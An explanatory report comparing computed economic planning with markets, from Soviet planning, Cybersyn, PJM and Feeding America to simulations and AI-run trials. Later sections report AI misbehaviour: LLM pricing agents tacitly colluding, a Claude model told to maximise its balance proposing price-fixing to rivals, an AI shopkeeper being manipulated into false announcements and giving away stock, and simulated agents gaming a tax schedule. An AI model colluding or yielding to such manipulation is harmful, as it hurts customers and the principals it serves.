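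## What has happened where computed plans replaced or guided markets?

Nobody has run a planetary plan, but governments, charities and companies have run smaller ones, many of them with computers. Five cases have left enough evidence to compare: Soviet planning, Chile's Cybersyn project, wholesale electricity in the United States, an American network of food banks, and Amazon's inventory management.

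### Soviet planning on paper

Soviet planners tried to allocate nearly everything that industry made. Communist Party leaders set the aims, usually putting heavy industry and weapons ahead of consumer goods. The state planning committee, Gosplan, turned those aims into targets with a method called material balances. For each important good, officials listed expected supply (production, imports and stocks) in one column and expected uses in another, then changed the figures until the columns matched.

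This method aimed only for a consistent plan, not the best one, and even consistency was hard to reach. In the earlier example of steel and electricity, officials who followed the chain of inputs only once would plan for 99 tonnes of steel when they needed 100. Thousands of goods had small gaps like this, and recalculating every balance by hand took too long. Officials usually closed a gap by ordering factories to use less material or by cutting supplies to low-priority users, often makers of consumer goods. Gosplan balanced only about 2,000 groups of goods and left tens of thousands more to ministries and supply agencies.

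The data came from factories. The ratchet effect gave them reason to understate what they could make, and the soft budget constraint gave them reason to overstate what they needed.

Western estimates put Soviet growth at 5 to 6% a year in the 1950s and about 2% by the early 1980s. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer calculated that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested in capital and education. The economic historian Robert Allen ranks the country among the most successful developing economies up to about 1970. These findings are compatible because moving peasants into steelworks raises output even under a crude plan, but once most of them have moved, growth depends on using steel and labour well.

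### Kantorovich's plywood

Kantorovich developed linear programming after engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust brought him a problem in 1937. They asked how to peel as much wood as possible, in fixed proportions of five kinds, using eight machines. *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner 1990) reprints the data. If every machine divided its time among the five kinds in the same way, the eight would peel about 75.3 units in a given time. Kantorovich's plan yields 78.7, or 4.6% more. His method started with a trial price for each kind of wood, then raised the price of whichever kind was running short, and reached the plan in seven rounds.

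Kantorovich saw immediately that the approach could work elsewhere. His 1939 booklet, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, also applies it to freight, farmland and building materials. He wrote to Gosplan suggesting reforms to the prices that planners used, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. Gardner thinks Kantorovich was lucky, since other people went to prison for similar letters.

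The Egorov plant, a railway-carriage factory in Leningrad, later used the method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. But nearby steel plants relied on that scrap. Party officials summoned Kantorovich and accused him of sabotaging the economy, and according to Gardner he escaped only because the military needed him for its nuclear programme. The factory had solved its own problem correctly, but the plan for the steel plants was still based on the old amount of scrap. In a market, the price of scrap would have risen, and the steel plants would have had to pay more or find other suppliers. Under Soviet planning, someone had to revise the steel plants' targets.

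Optimisation became respectable in the 1960s. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) reported that computers could quickly solve problems with thousands of constraints and tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. Planners had used such models to draw up long-term plans for some industries and to decide which crops to grow where. Gardner adds that Kantorovich considered it one of his greatest successes that planners began to price land, water and forests, which they had treated as free.

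Kantorovich was nevertheless dissatisfied. He said that many applications were one-off exercises and that nobody had found an effective way to use the methods for the national plan. The necessary data often contained large errors or didn't exist, because no one had needed them before. Planners could describe production better than they could describe what consumers wanted, which made it hard to choose an objective function. Managers were still judged by official prices instead of the optimal plan's shadow prices, and an industry that switched to better prices clashed with neighbouring industries. Success also depended, he said, on giving people a personal interest in supplying correct and complete information, which was "not an easy job either".

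Boldyrev and Düppe's *Programming the USSR* describes Kantorovich, who made these complaints, as more Soviet than rebel, a technocrat who worked through the country's institutions and wanted planning to succeed.

### The network nobody built

Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, first proposed a national network to connect the whole planned economy in 1962. Cosmos Institute notes that the CIA was worried enough to set up a task force on Soviet cybernetics. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the full version, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, to the Politburo, the party's top committee. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the system would still have allocated goods by state plan instead of by market prices. Computer models would have sped up the planning by predicting equilibria.

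Glushkov's budget shows how unreliable figures about OGAS can be. New East Digital Archive gives it as 20 billion roubles over 30 years, with 300,000 operators, and converts the sum to about 333 million dollars using a recent exchange rate. At the official 1970 rate, it was about 22 billion dollars, or roughly 180 billion in today's money. Cosmos Institute's figure is more than a trillion.

Cosmos Institute thinks the leadership refused because of the cost. Other accounts put more weight on rivalry inside the government. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan as the main opponents, and says the two agencies feared losing influence. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, blames unregulated competition between self-interested institutions, and says the socialists behaved like capitalists. Gerovitch's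 *InterNyet* (2008) examines how officials debated and revised several such proposals in the 1960s and 1970s. The Soviet Union ended up with separate systems that ministries and factories built for themselves.

### Was computing the missing piece?

One popular view is that Soviet planning failed because it came before there were enough computers. A census in January 1970 did show a shortage, with 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Soviet factories built only about 350 of their best scientific machine, the BESM-6, in 20 years. In 1990, Gardner thought that even the computers of that time couldn't store and process the data for a detailed optimal plan.

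But several of the failures had little to do with arithmetic. The Egorov plant computed its answer, but its neighbours' targets caused trouble. In 1975 Kantorovich listed the difficulty of solving very large problems as an obstacle, but he also listed missing data, wrong prices and people with no reason to be honest, which a faster computer would not have fixed. The agencies that opposed OGAS could have withheld the data it needed. And if factories had padded their figures, a better computer would have used them to produce a consistent plan that didn't match the real economy.

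Soviet history shows that computing power was not enough, but it leaves open how much it could have helped if data and incentives had been better. OGAS was never built, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. If Glushkov's network had recorded deliveries automatically, factories would have found some lies harder to tell.

### Cybersyn

Chile came closer to building such a system. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was rapidly nationalising industry, and it invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the new state companies. New Statesman's *New Times* says a network of 500 telex machines, which sent typed messages over wires, transmitted figures on output, energy use and labour to two mainframe computers. Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), follow Eden Medina's history of the project and say there was only one mainframe.

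The computer's program, Cyberstride, compared each new figure from a factory with earlier ones and raised an alarm if the pattern had changed. It did not decide who got what. If a mill's output suddenly fell, managers and officials had to work out why and find a solution. The program had no objective function. The government set the general aims, and engineers visited each plant to choose which numbers to watch.

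The design had three other parts, of which the telex network was the most useful. A simulation of the whole economy produced some models, but Shalizi found no sign that any decision-maker consulted them. The futuristic operations room that made Cybersyn famous had screens that weren't connected to a computer, so graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Data took so long to pass through the mainframe that alarms arrived too late to be useful, and busy managers had little reason to keep sending figures. Medina (2011) records in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the system remained unfinished.

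Cybersyn's one real test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike nationwide against the government. Officials used the telex machines to find out which goods were stuck where and to direct the trucks they still controlled. The encyclopedia entry *Project Cybersyn* reports an official's claim that the machines helped supply Santiago with only about 200 trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

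In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards (2026) tried to measure the effect using monthly data on 20 sectors and a model of how much each should have suffered from the loss of transport. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9%. The four sectors the government prioritized did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 points on the output index. Four sectors picked at random would show at least as large an advantage over the rest about one time in ten, so chance could explain the result.

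Even if the advantage was real, the telex network may not have caused it. The advantage was concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and help from the army, all of which make deliveries easier. In food and drink, where coordination mattered most, Edwards found no measurable protection. Shalizi adds that telegrams could have done everything the telex machines did, and that the strike ended because Allende brought generals into his cabinet. The army overthrew him in September 1973, and the project ended with his government.

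Both sides of the planning debate have claimed Cybersyn as evidence. Martinez, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, cites the shortages and black markets of those years as a sign that computerised planning fails. But the government had imposed price controls on thousands of goods, which would have caused shortages with or without Cybersyn. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), from the socialist side, calls the project a "masterful branding effort". That judgement fits the evidence better, because Cybersyn never planned the economy. It was an early warning system that worked too slowly.

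### Electricity, where the computer sets the price

Grid operators do something much closer to what Kantorovich had in mind. PJM, the largest in the United States, runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. About every five minutes, its computers calculate how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. PJM takes the prices at which electricity is traded from the shadow prices of that solution.

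Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts. Power stations to the west offer 600 at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant beside the city offers 300 at 50 dollars. The line from the west can carry only 400. The cheapest plan takes 400 from the west and 100 from the gas plant, and costs 13,000 dollars an hour. An extra megawatt-hour for the city would have to come from the gas plant, so the price in the city is 50 dollars, while in the west it is 20. One more megawatt of capacity on the line would save 30 dollars an hour, which is the line's shadow price. PJM publishes prices like these for roughly 10,000 places.

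Federal regulators approve the rules, so they ultimately set the aim. Meters and sensors report the physical data every few seconds. Plant owners provide the cost data by submitting offers that state how much they will produce at what price. Those offers depend on the price of fuel, which the owners buy in ordinary markets. If the price of gas doubles, the owner of a gas plant raises its offer and the computer uses that plant less.

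Central calculation has an advantage over private trading in electricity. Physics, rather than the contract, determines the path that power takes, so a sale between two companies can overload a line that neither of them uses. The economists Erin Mansur and Matthew White studied a group of Midwestern power companies that joined PJM's auction in 2004, having previously traded with its members through private deals. Trade between the two areas rose sharply although the power stations and lines were the same, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the change. The economist Steve Cicala compared American regions that switched to market-based dispatch between 1999 and 2012 with those where utilities still scheduled their own plants. He estimated that the switch saved about 3 billion dollars a year in production costs.

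These results show that central optimisation and markets can be combined. A single computer makes the allocation, but independent owners supply the offers, keep the profits and bear the losses.

The grid also has most of the problems from earlier sections, on a smaller scale. A large power station costs a lot to start, and prices may not cover that cost, as with shadow prices and the workshop's steel mould. PJM therefore solves a harder problem the day before, deciding which stations to switch on, and pays some owners extra. Owners may also misreport. Companies in California's first electricity market drove up prices in 2000 and 2001 by holding back power, and PJM has an independent monitor that compares offers with costs. Somebody also has to decide how bad a blackout is. Regulators in Texas, which has its own grid, capped prices at 9,000 dollars per megawatt-hour at the time of the deadly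 winter storm of February 2021, and later lowered the cap to 5,000.

Even if the optimiser dispatches existing power stations perfectly, there may be too few of them, and new ones take years to build. To make sure there is enough capacity, PJM holds separate auctions in which owners promise to have it available. The auction price rose from about 29 dollars per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about 270 for the next year, partly because PJM expected data centres to need much more power.

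### Potatoes for Idaho

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, switched from a central plan to a kind of market. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the change. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the new system, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, though his figures come from 64,570 auctions.

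Until 2005 the charity Feeding America aimed to give every food bank the same weight of food for each poor person in its area. When a donor offered a truckload, the charity called the food bank that had received the least relative to need. That food bank had four to six hours to accept before the charity called the next one. The plan succeeded by its own measure, since a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food.

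The problem was how Feeding America measured food banks' needs. It supplied only about a quarter of the food that they handed out and knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) reports that Roger, the food bank's director, told Prendergast he was "sick of potatoes". Feeding America also counted a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of cereal, and it couldn't know which food banks had full fridges.

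The replacement gives each food bank an income in an artificial currency called shares, based on the needs of its area. Food banks use the shares to bid on about 50 truckloads a day, in two rounds of sealed bids. At midnight the charity redistributes the spent shares in proportion to need, so if food banks have spent 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total need gets 200. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid together for part of a truckload. Food banks can also bid a negative price, which means they receive shares for taking food that nobody else wants.

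Some directors hated the idea. One told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." That director later became one of the system's keenest users. The committee also rejected Prendergast's proposal for a second-price auction, in which bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them. It preferred to have winners pay what they bid, because everyone would understand that rule.

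The auctions soon showed how wrong the old measure was. Between 2005 and 2011, a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Produce was this cheap because food banks already had so much from other donors that more of it was worth almost nothing to them.

Prendergast calls food banks that mostly bought expensive goods "food rich" and those that mostly bought cheap goods "food poor". Compared with the old system, the food poor received 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food. The food rich received less of both because they left many of their shares unspent. Much of the gain came from short-term adjustments, such as buying pasta in a month when local farmers had already delivered milk. Food banks also began selling each other about 12 million pounds of surplus food a year through the auctions.

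The total supply grew much more than that. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* puts the increase at roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change, but it is less clear how much of this the auctions caused. The food banks were still bidding twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

A present-day planner could avoid the potato mistake by reading every food bank's stock records. Bids also reflect facts that are harder to record, such as a broken truck, a volunteer shortage or what local families will cook. Prendergast calculates that even a better central formula, using what Feeding America knew at the time, would have fallen far short of the auctions' results.

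He thinks the change's success depended on the details that protected small food banks, so he doesn't regard it as a victory for markets as such. The charity no longer decides what each food bank should have, but it still decides how much each can spend, which is the most political part of the allocation.

### What Amazon's plan takes from outside

For hundreds of millions of products, Amazon decides how many to buy and which warehouses to put them in. Its managers answer to shareholders and set the goal, which is broadly long-term profit with fast delivery. The data come from the company's own orders, searches and deliveries.

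A standard formula for such decisions shows what the plan depends on. Suppose Amazon buys a kettle for 20 dollars, sells it for 30 and can clear leftovers at 15. Each kettle too few loses a profit of 10 dollars, and each kettle too many loses 5. It should order enough to meet demand with a probability of

10 / (10 + 5) = 2/3.

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 700 and 1,000, the best order is 900 kettles. If the supplier raises its price to 25 dollars, the two losses swap, the probability falls to 1/3 and the best order is 800. The computer forecasts demand, but other people determine the prices in the formula. Suppliers can sell to someone else, customers can shop elsewhere, and the clearance price depends on what bargain hunters will pay.

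Better algorithms improve the plan. In a real trial that Amazon researchers described in 2022, a system that learned its ordering policy by trial and error in simulations held about 12% less stock than the existing system, with no clear loss of revenue. But Amazon also built too much warehouse space during the pandemic, and it estimated that the spare capacity added about $2 billion to its costs in the first quarter of 2022. It noticed the mistake because the losses showed up in its accounts, and it then cancelled or delayed new buildings.

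Some socialists see such companies as proof that planning works. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue this in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They point out that no market operates between Walmart's warehouses and its stores, although the company is as large as some national economies. They contrast it with the department store Sears, whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split it into some 30 units that had to compete and bargain with each other. The units fought over advertising space and neglected the company as a whole, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018.

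Walmart coordinates a very large organisation by instruction, which is a problem for anyone who claims that all planning on that scale must fail. But its sales overstate how much it plans. It sold goods and services worth about 681 billion dollars in the year to January 2025, and roughly three quarters of that went on the cost of what it sold. Walmart plans how milk gets from a supplier to a shelf, but it doesn't have to decide how many cows there should be, what feed they eat or whether the steel for milk tanks would be more useful in a bridge. On Amazon, independent sellers who choose their own stock and prices account for about 60% of the items sold.

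The argument also rests only on firms that survived. Kmart planned its stock centrally too, and went bankrupt in 2002. When a retailer fails, its rivals take over its shops, staff and customers, so shoppers hardly notice the bad plan. Sears's collapse can't be blamed on internal markets alone, because it had also neglected its shops for years while customers moved online.

### What the better plans had in common

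The Plywood Trust's problem deserves its own row in a comparison, because it succeeded inside the Soviet system.

| Case | What it covered | Aim | Main data | Source of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet economy | Nearly all industry | The party's priorities | Factories' reports | Officials |
| Plywood Trust | Eight machines | Most wood in fixed proportions | Machine speeds | The plan itself |
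| Cybersyn | State factories | None that a computer could maximise | Factories' reports | Mostly government controls |
| PJM | Electricity | Lowest cost of meeting demand | Meters and owners' offers | The plan, using offers based on fuel markets |
| Feeding America since 2005 | Donated food | Food according to need and choice | Bids | Internal auctions |
| Amazon | One company's stock | Profit | Its own sales | Outside markets |

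The plans that worked were narrow. PJM allocates one product, and a megawatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. PJM doesn't have to work out whether people would rather have electricity or other goods, because customers have already decided that through their own spending.

Their aims were also easy to measure, so failure was visible. A grid that doesn't meet demand has blackouts, and an unprofitable warehouse shows up in the accounts. But a measurable aim can still be the wrong one. The old Feeding America system met its target almost exactly while sending potatoes to Idaho, which already had plenty.

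Physical data helped because they are hard to fake. An engineer can time a peeling machine, and a meter shows how much power a station delivered. Soviet planners mostly had to trust factories' own reports. Cybersyn used such reports too, and Shalizi suspects that managers would have started to fudge them if the system had become important.

PJM and Amazon also plan with prices from outside markets, which reflect what gas or a kettle is worth in other uses. The plywood engineers did not need such prices because the Trust had already fixed the proportions of wood it wanted. Feeding America has no outside prices either, so it generates its own by letting food banks bid. A planner can therefore do without an outside market if somebody has settled the relative value of everything in the plan, or if users can bid for it. The Soviet economy met neither condition on any large scale.

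Six cases can't show which of these features matters most, since the successes tend to have several at once. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to computing, such as war, dictatorship and a truck strike.

### How far they are from a planetary plan

All of these systems were much smaller than a planetary plan would be. PJM's roughly 10,000 prices are all for electricity, at different locations. Shalizi's figure of 12 billion variables for the Soviet Union alone is over a million times as large. Amazon's net sales in 2024 were about 638 billion dollars, less than 1% of world output, and even that overstates its share, because sales include the value of what suppliers made. Feeding America moved about 136,000 tonnes of food a year, equal to the weight of grain the world's farmers harvest in 25 minutes on average. The Soviet plan was by far the broadest, and it covered about one in eighteen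 of the world's people.

Besides being smaller than a planetary planner, every one of these planners had an outside world to learn from and fall back on. Amazon can copy a competitor, PJM can import power from a neighbouring grid, and the Soviet Union bought grain from the United States when its own harvests failed. In 1958 the Soviet bloc's trade organisation, Comecon, even agreed to base the prices of goods traded between its members on those in capitalist world markets. A planner in charge of the whole planet would have no outside prices to copy, and would have to calculate its own from people's reports or let people trade.

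## What have simulations and AI-run trials shown?

Researchers can compare AI planning with markets in simulated economies, and they have let AI systems run small shops and bargain with each other over real goods. They can't give half a country an AI planner and compare it with the other half.

### A planner that won every time

Fernández Salguero published a direct comparison of planning and markets in June 2026. His program generates imaginary economies, each with 150 sectors, 140 firms and an input-output table, and tests how well three systems meet the same demand.

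The planner's demand figures have an average error of about 3%. It uses the table to calculate how much each sector should produce. It also raises output in essential sectors to at least 94% of demand where capacity allows. In the market, firms produce more when they expect a bigger profit, and prices adjust to shortages over ten rounds. The third system is an augmented market with steadier prices and a larger reserve supply.

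The program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of people's rights. It adds these up using 25 sets of weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one view of what matters. Lower scores are better. The holdout worlds are economies that the program reserves for a final test.

| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
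| Mean loss, ten training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss, five holdout worlds | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner beat the augmented market in every world and under every set of weights. The program also searched for conditions, such as bad data, broken transport and corrupt officials, that would make the planner do worse than the market, but found none. The planner's lead was smallest when capacity was short, when its loss reached 96% of the augmented market's under the least favourable weights.

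### Why this doesn't show that planning is better

Fernández Salguero says that his results don't show planning to be superior, mainly because the market he compared it with was so weak. Only the planner uses the input-output table. Firms in the market can make steel without buying electricity, which makes production easier for them, but it also means that firms that depend on electricity get no signal when it is scarce.

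Many sectors have no firms. The program assigns each of the 140 firms at random to one of 150 sectors, so each sector has a 39% chance of getting none. In a representative world, 61 sectors (40.7%) were empty. No firm can move into an empty sector, however high the price rises there, although attracting new producers is one of the main effects of high prices in a real market.

The sectors without firms explain only part of the gap. If two fifths of the essential sectors had no firms in the fuel crisis and supplied nothing, they would account for about 41 of the market's 78 points of unmet demand. The sectors with firms must then have failed to meet more than 60% of their demand. A market that leaves most essential demand unmet even where there are producers is a poor model of real markets, though real markets also do badly in some crises.

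The scoring also favours the planner. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so a planner that seized farms or read people's messages would get the same score as one that didn't. The scoring also tends to give extra weight to unmet demand for essential goods, and only the planner has a rule that puts those goods first. Governments in market economies also prioritise essentials in a crisis, by keeping emergency reserves and rationing fuel, so the benchmark partly compares having such a rule with not having one.

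Another error makes both sides' results look better than they are. In the earlier steel example, making 100 tonnes used up 10 of them. If limited capacity holds output to 90 tonnes, only 81 are left for people to use, but this program would record that it had fully met a demand for 90.

Running the program more often can't correct any of this. Fernández Salguero tried another 100 worlds and the planner won in all of them, but every world had the same rules. He describes the benchmark as a prototype for better tests. Its firmest result is that the program solved the input-output equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, which supports the earlier conclusion that adding up inputs is no longer an obstacle.

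### Planning a village

In 2020 Samothrakis tested a planner but did not compare it with a market. His largest calculations took less than 20 seconds on a desktop computer, but they solved only the input-output equations. The economy he simulated over time was a village of 1,300 aliens with two consumer goods and one tool.

Samothrakis scores a plan by the need it serves worst. A plan that delivers 90% of the bread people should get and 40% of the medicine scores 40%. The village starts out too poor to meet its needs, so the planner divides each day's output between consumption and investment. The score rose exponentially as the investments paid off. When Samothrakis added random losses of stock, villages that invested too little collapsed and never recovered.

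The simulation assumes that everyone cooperates. Samothrakis also excludes scarce goods from his plan and expects many new products to come from the market, which the plan is meant to complement. These exclusions make the plan more practical but leave out the hardest choices.

### An AI that sets taxes

Other researchers have used AI to set the rules of an economy and left the participants to make their own decisions. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income taxes. In their simulation, four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The planner sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten years, and the program shares the revenue equally among the agents.

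The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error. Each agent gets a reward for income after tax and a penalty for work, while the planner gets a reward for the welfare of the whole group. If they all started learning at once, taxes would change before the agents could adapt. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random taxes first, then let the planner start improving its own tax policy.

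They checked the method on a simpler economy of 100 agents who each make one decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already worked out a formula for the best taxes in that case, and the AI planner found nearly the same ones. In the building game, which is too complicated for the formula, the AI's taxes beat the formula's by 8% with four agents and 2% with ten on a measure of welfare that gave poorer agents more weight, the opposite of what a market does. On equality multiplied by productivity, the margins were 12% and 8.6%.

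The agents also learned to avoid tax by varying their income from year to year. In the four-agent game, the AI planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates above and below that range. Suppose the high rate is 50% and the others are 10%. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 in tax. If it earns 39 in one year and 261 in the next, it pays only about 78. The AI planner beat the alternatives despite this avoidance.

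Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for real policy. Nobody can give a simple explanation of why the AI chose these tax rates, and voters might reasonably want one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on how welfare is measured and on whether the simulation includes all the ways people would respond. The simulated agents can't, for example, emigrate, hide their income or vote the planner out. *LLM Economist* (2025) extends this work using language models, which make it possible to simulate agents with more varied backgrounds.

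### Rules that people vote for

Raphael Koster and co-authors at DeepMind tested an AI's rules on real people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Players started with different amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

Suppose Ana puts in 5 of her 10 coins, Ben puts in all 4 of his, and the fund of 9 doubles to 18. The researchers compared three standard rules:

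- Equal shares give each of them 9. Players have little reason to contribute under this rule, and contributions fell as the game went on.
- Shares in proportion to the amount contributed give Ana 10 and Ben 8.
- Shares in proportion to the fraction of their own money that they contributed give Ana 6 and Ben 12.

The AI was meant to design a rule that people would prefer to all of these. The researchers trained computer models to imitate how people played and voted, then had the AI search for a rule that these models would vote for. When new groups of people played under the AI's rule and its rivals, a majority voted for the AI's. The AI's rule rewarded people for giving a large fraction of what they had, and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half.

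This method lets people judge the results without first agreeing on an objective function. But the players risked only small sums in a short game, and a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. In a follow-up published in 2025, Koster and co-authors trained an AI to share out a common resource that runs out if people take too much and give nothing back. The AI kept more players contributing than the standard rules did. The researchers then used what it had learned to write a simpler rule that worked about as well and that players preferred.

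### An AI runs a shop

*Project Vend*, a trial by the AI company Anthropic, tested how well an AI model could handle simple economic decisions. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the fridge.

The shop lost money. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, and the model only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold cola for 3 dollars next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. It bought tungsten cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them at a loss. It raised a price because of high demand only once during the month. The model had the information it needed for most of these decisions, so its mistakes came from poor judgement.

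Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes better results from newer models with improved tools. The models always had access to what each item had cost, and their instructions required them to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The researchers also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive to impose discipline. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks this happened partly because both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. This is a small piece of evidence against Patel's picture of firms run by copies of one manager, and it supports the earlier worry that copies make the same mistakes. A separate agent that only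 designed and sold branded merchandise was more useful.

Customers could still manipulate the AI shopkeeper. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper accepted this and announced that the colleague had been elected chief executive. The company also put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the AI into giving away most of its stock. The AI systems still needed a lot of human help. Managers who want softer targets could exploit a planner that is this easy to persuade.

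### When agents bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of whether AI agents could trade on people's behalf. Each of 69 Anthropic employees told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of 100 dollars. The agents then bargained without further instructions, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

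The researchers also ran copies of the market in which half the participants, chosen at random, had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. When a strong seller faced a weak buyer, the average price was 30% higher than when both agents were strong.

Participants didn't notice the difference, rating deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. Competition may therefore fail to drive out poor agents. But the participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues. The trial shows that agents can make a small market work, but it doesn't show whether they improve it, because there was no comparison with people bargaining for themselves.

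*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tested a larger market with simulated customers and businesses. In one version, agents for 100 customers look for a meal among 300 restaurants. Each customer wants particular dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, and a meal that lacks even one of them is worth nothing. An agent that pays 9 dollars for a meal worth 20 to its customer gains 11, while one that pays 8 for the wrong meal loses 8.

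When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total, but a central search system had already done much of the selection for them. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the better models still beat a rule of buying the cheapest meal without checking its features.

When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A market of such agents would make poor use of the knowledge that Hayek thought markets bring together.

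Bansal and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the models' limits and the design of the test, and may not be a lasting feature of such markets. AI companies have released much more capable models since these trials, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen now.

### Can AI sellers keep prices high?

Capable agents may also weaken competition. If two dairies sell the same milk, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price towards cost. But if each expects the other to respond to any cut with a price war, both may keep the price high without agreeing to.

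The economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can learn by trial and error to set prices above the competitive level. This typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too slow for most real shops. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models need much less practice. Pairs of GPT-4 agents, each setting prices for its own firm, soon settled on prices well above the competitive level. They couldn't message each other and saw only past prices and their own results.

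Small differences in the instructions changed how high prices went. Prices stayed lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A firm could therefore cause collusion by accident, and an inspector who read its instructions might find nothing wrong. The study used a simple market with few sellers, where collusion is easiest, so prices might well stay lower with many sellers or with new sellers entering the market.

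Agents that can message each other may collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company that helped run the office shop, reported on a simulated contest between AI-run vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its rivals, and they agreed.

A comparison of planning with markets would therefore overstate how well markets work if it assumed perfect competition between AI agents. But a planner that relied on bids from AI agents could also get distorted figures, because Fish and her co-authors found similar behaviour in auctions.

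### What a fair test would need

Both systems should face the same physical limits. Fernández Salguero proposes that every plan and every market outcome satisfy

y ≤ c and Ay + f ≤ y + m,

where y is what each sector makes, c is its capacity, A is the input-output table, f is what reaches final users, and m is what comes from imports or stocks. The program should then score f instead of y. Firms would have to buy their inputs, and new firms could enter a sector if they paid to set up. The planner would have to pay for new factories too, and wait for them.

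The same people should also hold the information at the start under both systems. Welders would know how much steel a tank takes, and households would know what they want. The planner could learn this from reports and sensors, and firms could learn it from prices and contracts, with delays, errors and costs on both sides. Participants should also be able to lie. In the current benchmark's honesty test, participants who exaggerate their needs lose out, but the planner checks their claims against a signal that nobody can tamper with, and they all exaggerate at once. A better test would look for the most profitable lie one participant could tell, then let groups lie together.

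A fair test should also separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the economic system. Researchers could run both the planner and the market with and without a rule that puts essential goods first. If the rule reduced shortages by the same amount in both, the improvement would be due to the rule. Researchers should also report each type of loss separately, because a large supply of milk can offset a violation of rights in a single total.

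Researchers could test the simulation against a real economy by giving it a country's figures from before a fuel crisis and checking whether its market predicts the shortages and queues that followed. There is no such record for checking its predictions about a planner, so there would be little reason to trust them unless the simulation passed this test.

Outsiders should try to break the system after its designers have finished changing it. The current benchmark's search for weaknesses took 18 steps in each kind of world and covered ten kinds of trouble. Testing every combination of just a high and a low level of each would take 1,024 runs. An outside team could also change the structure of the economy, for example by making several suppliers fail together or letting firms form a cartel.

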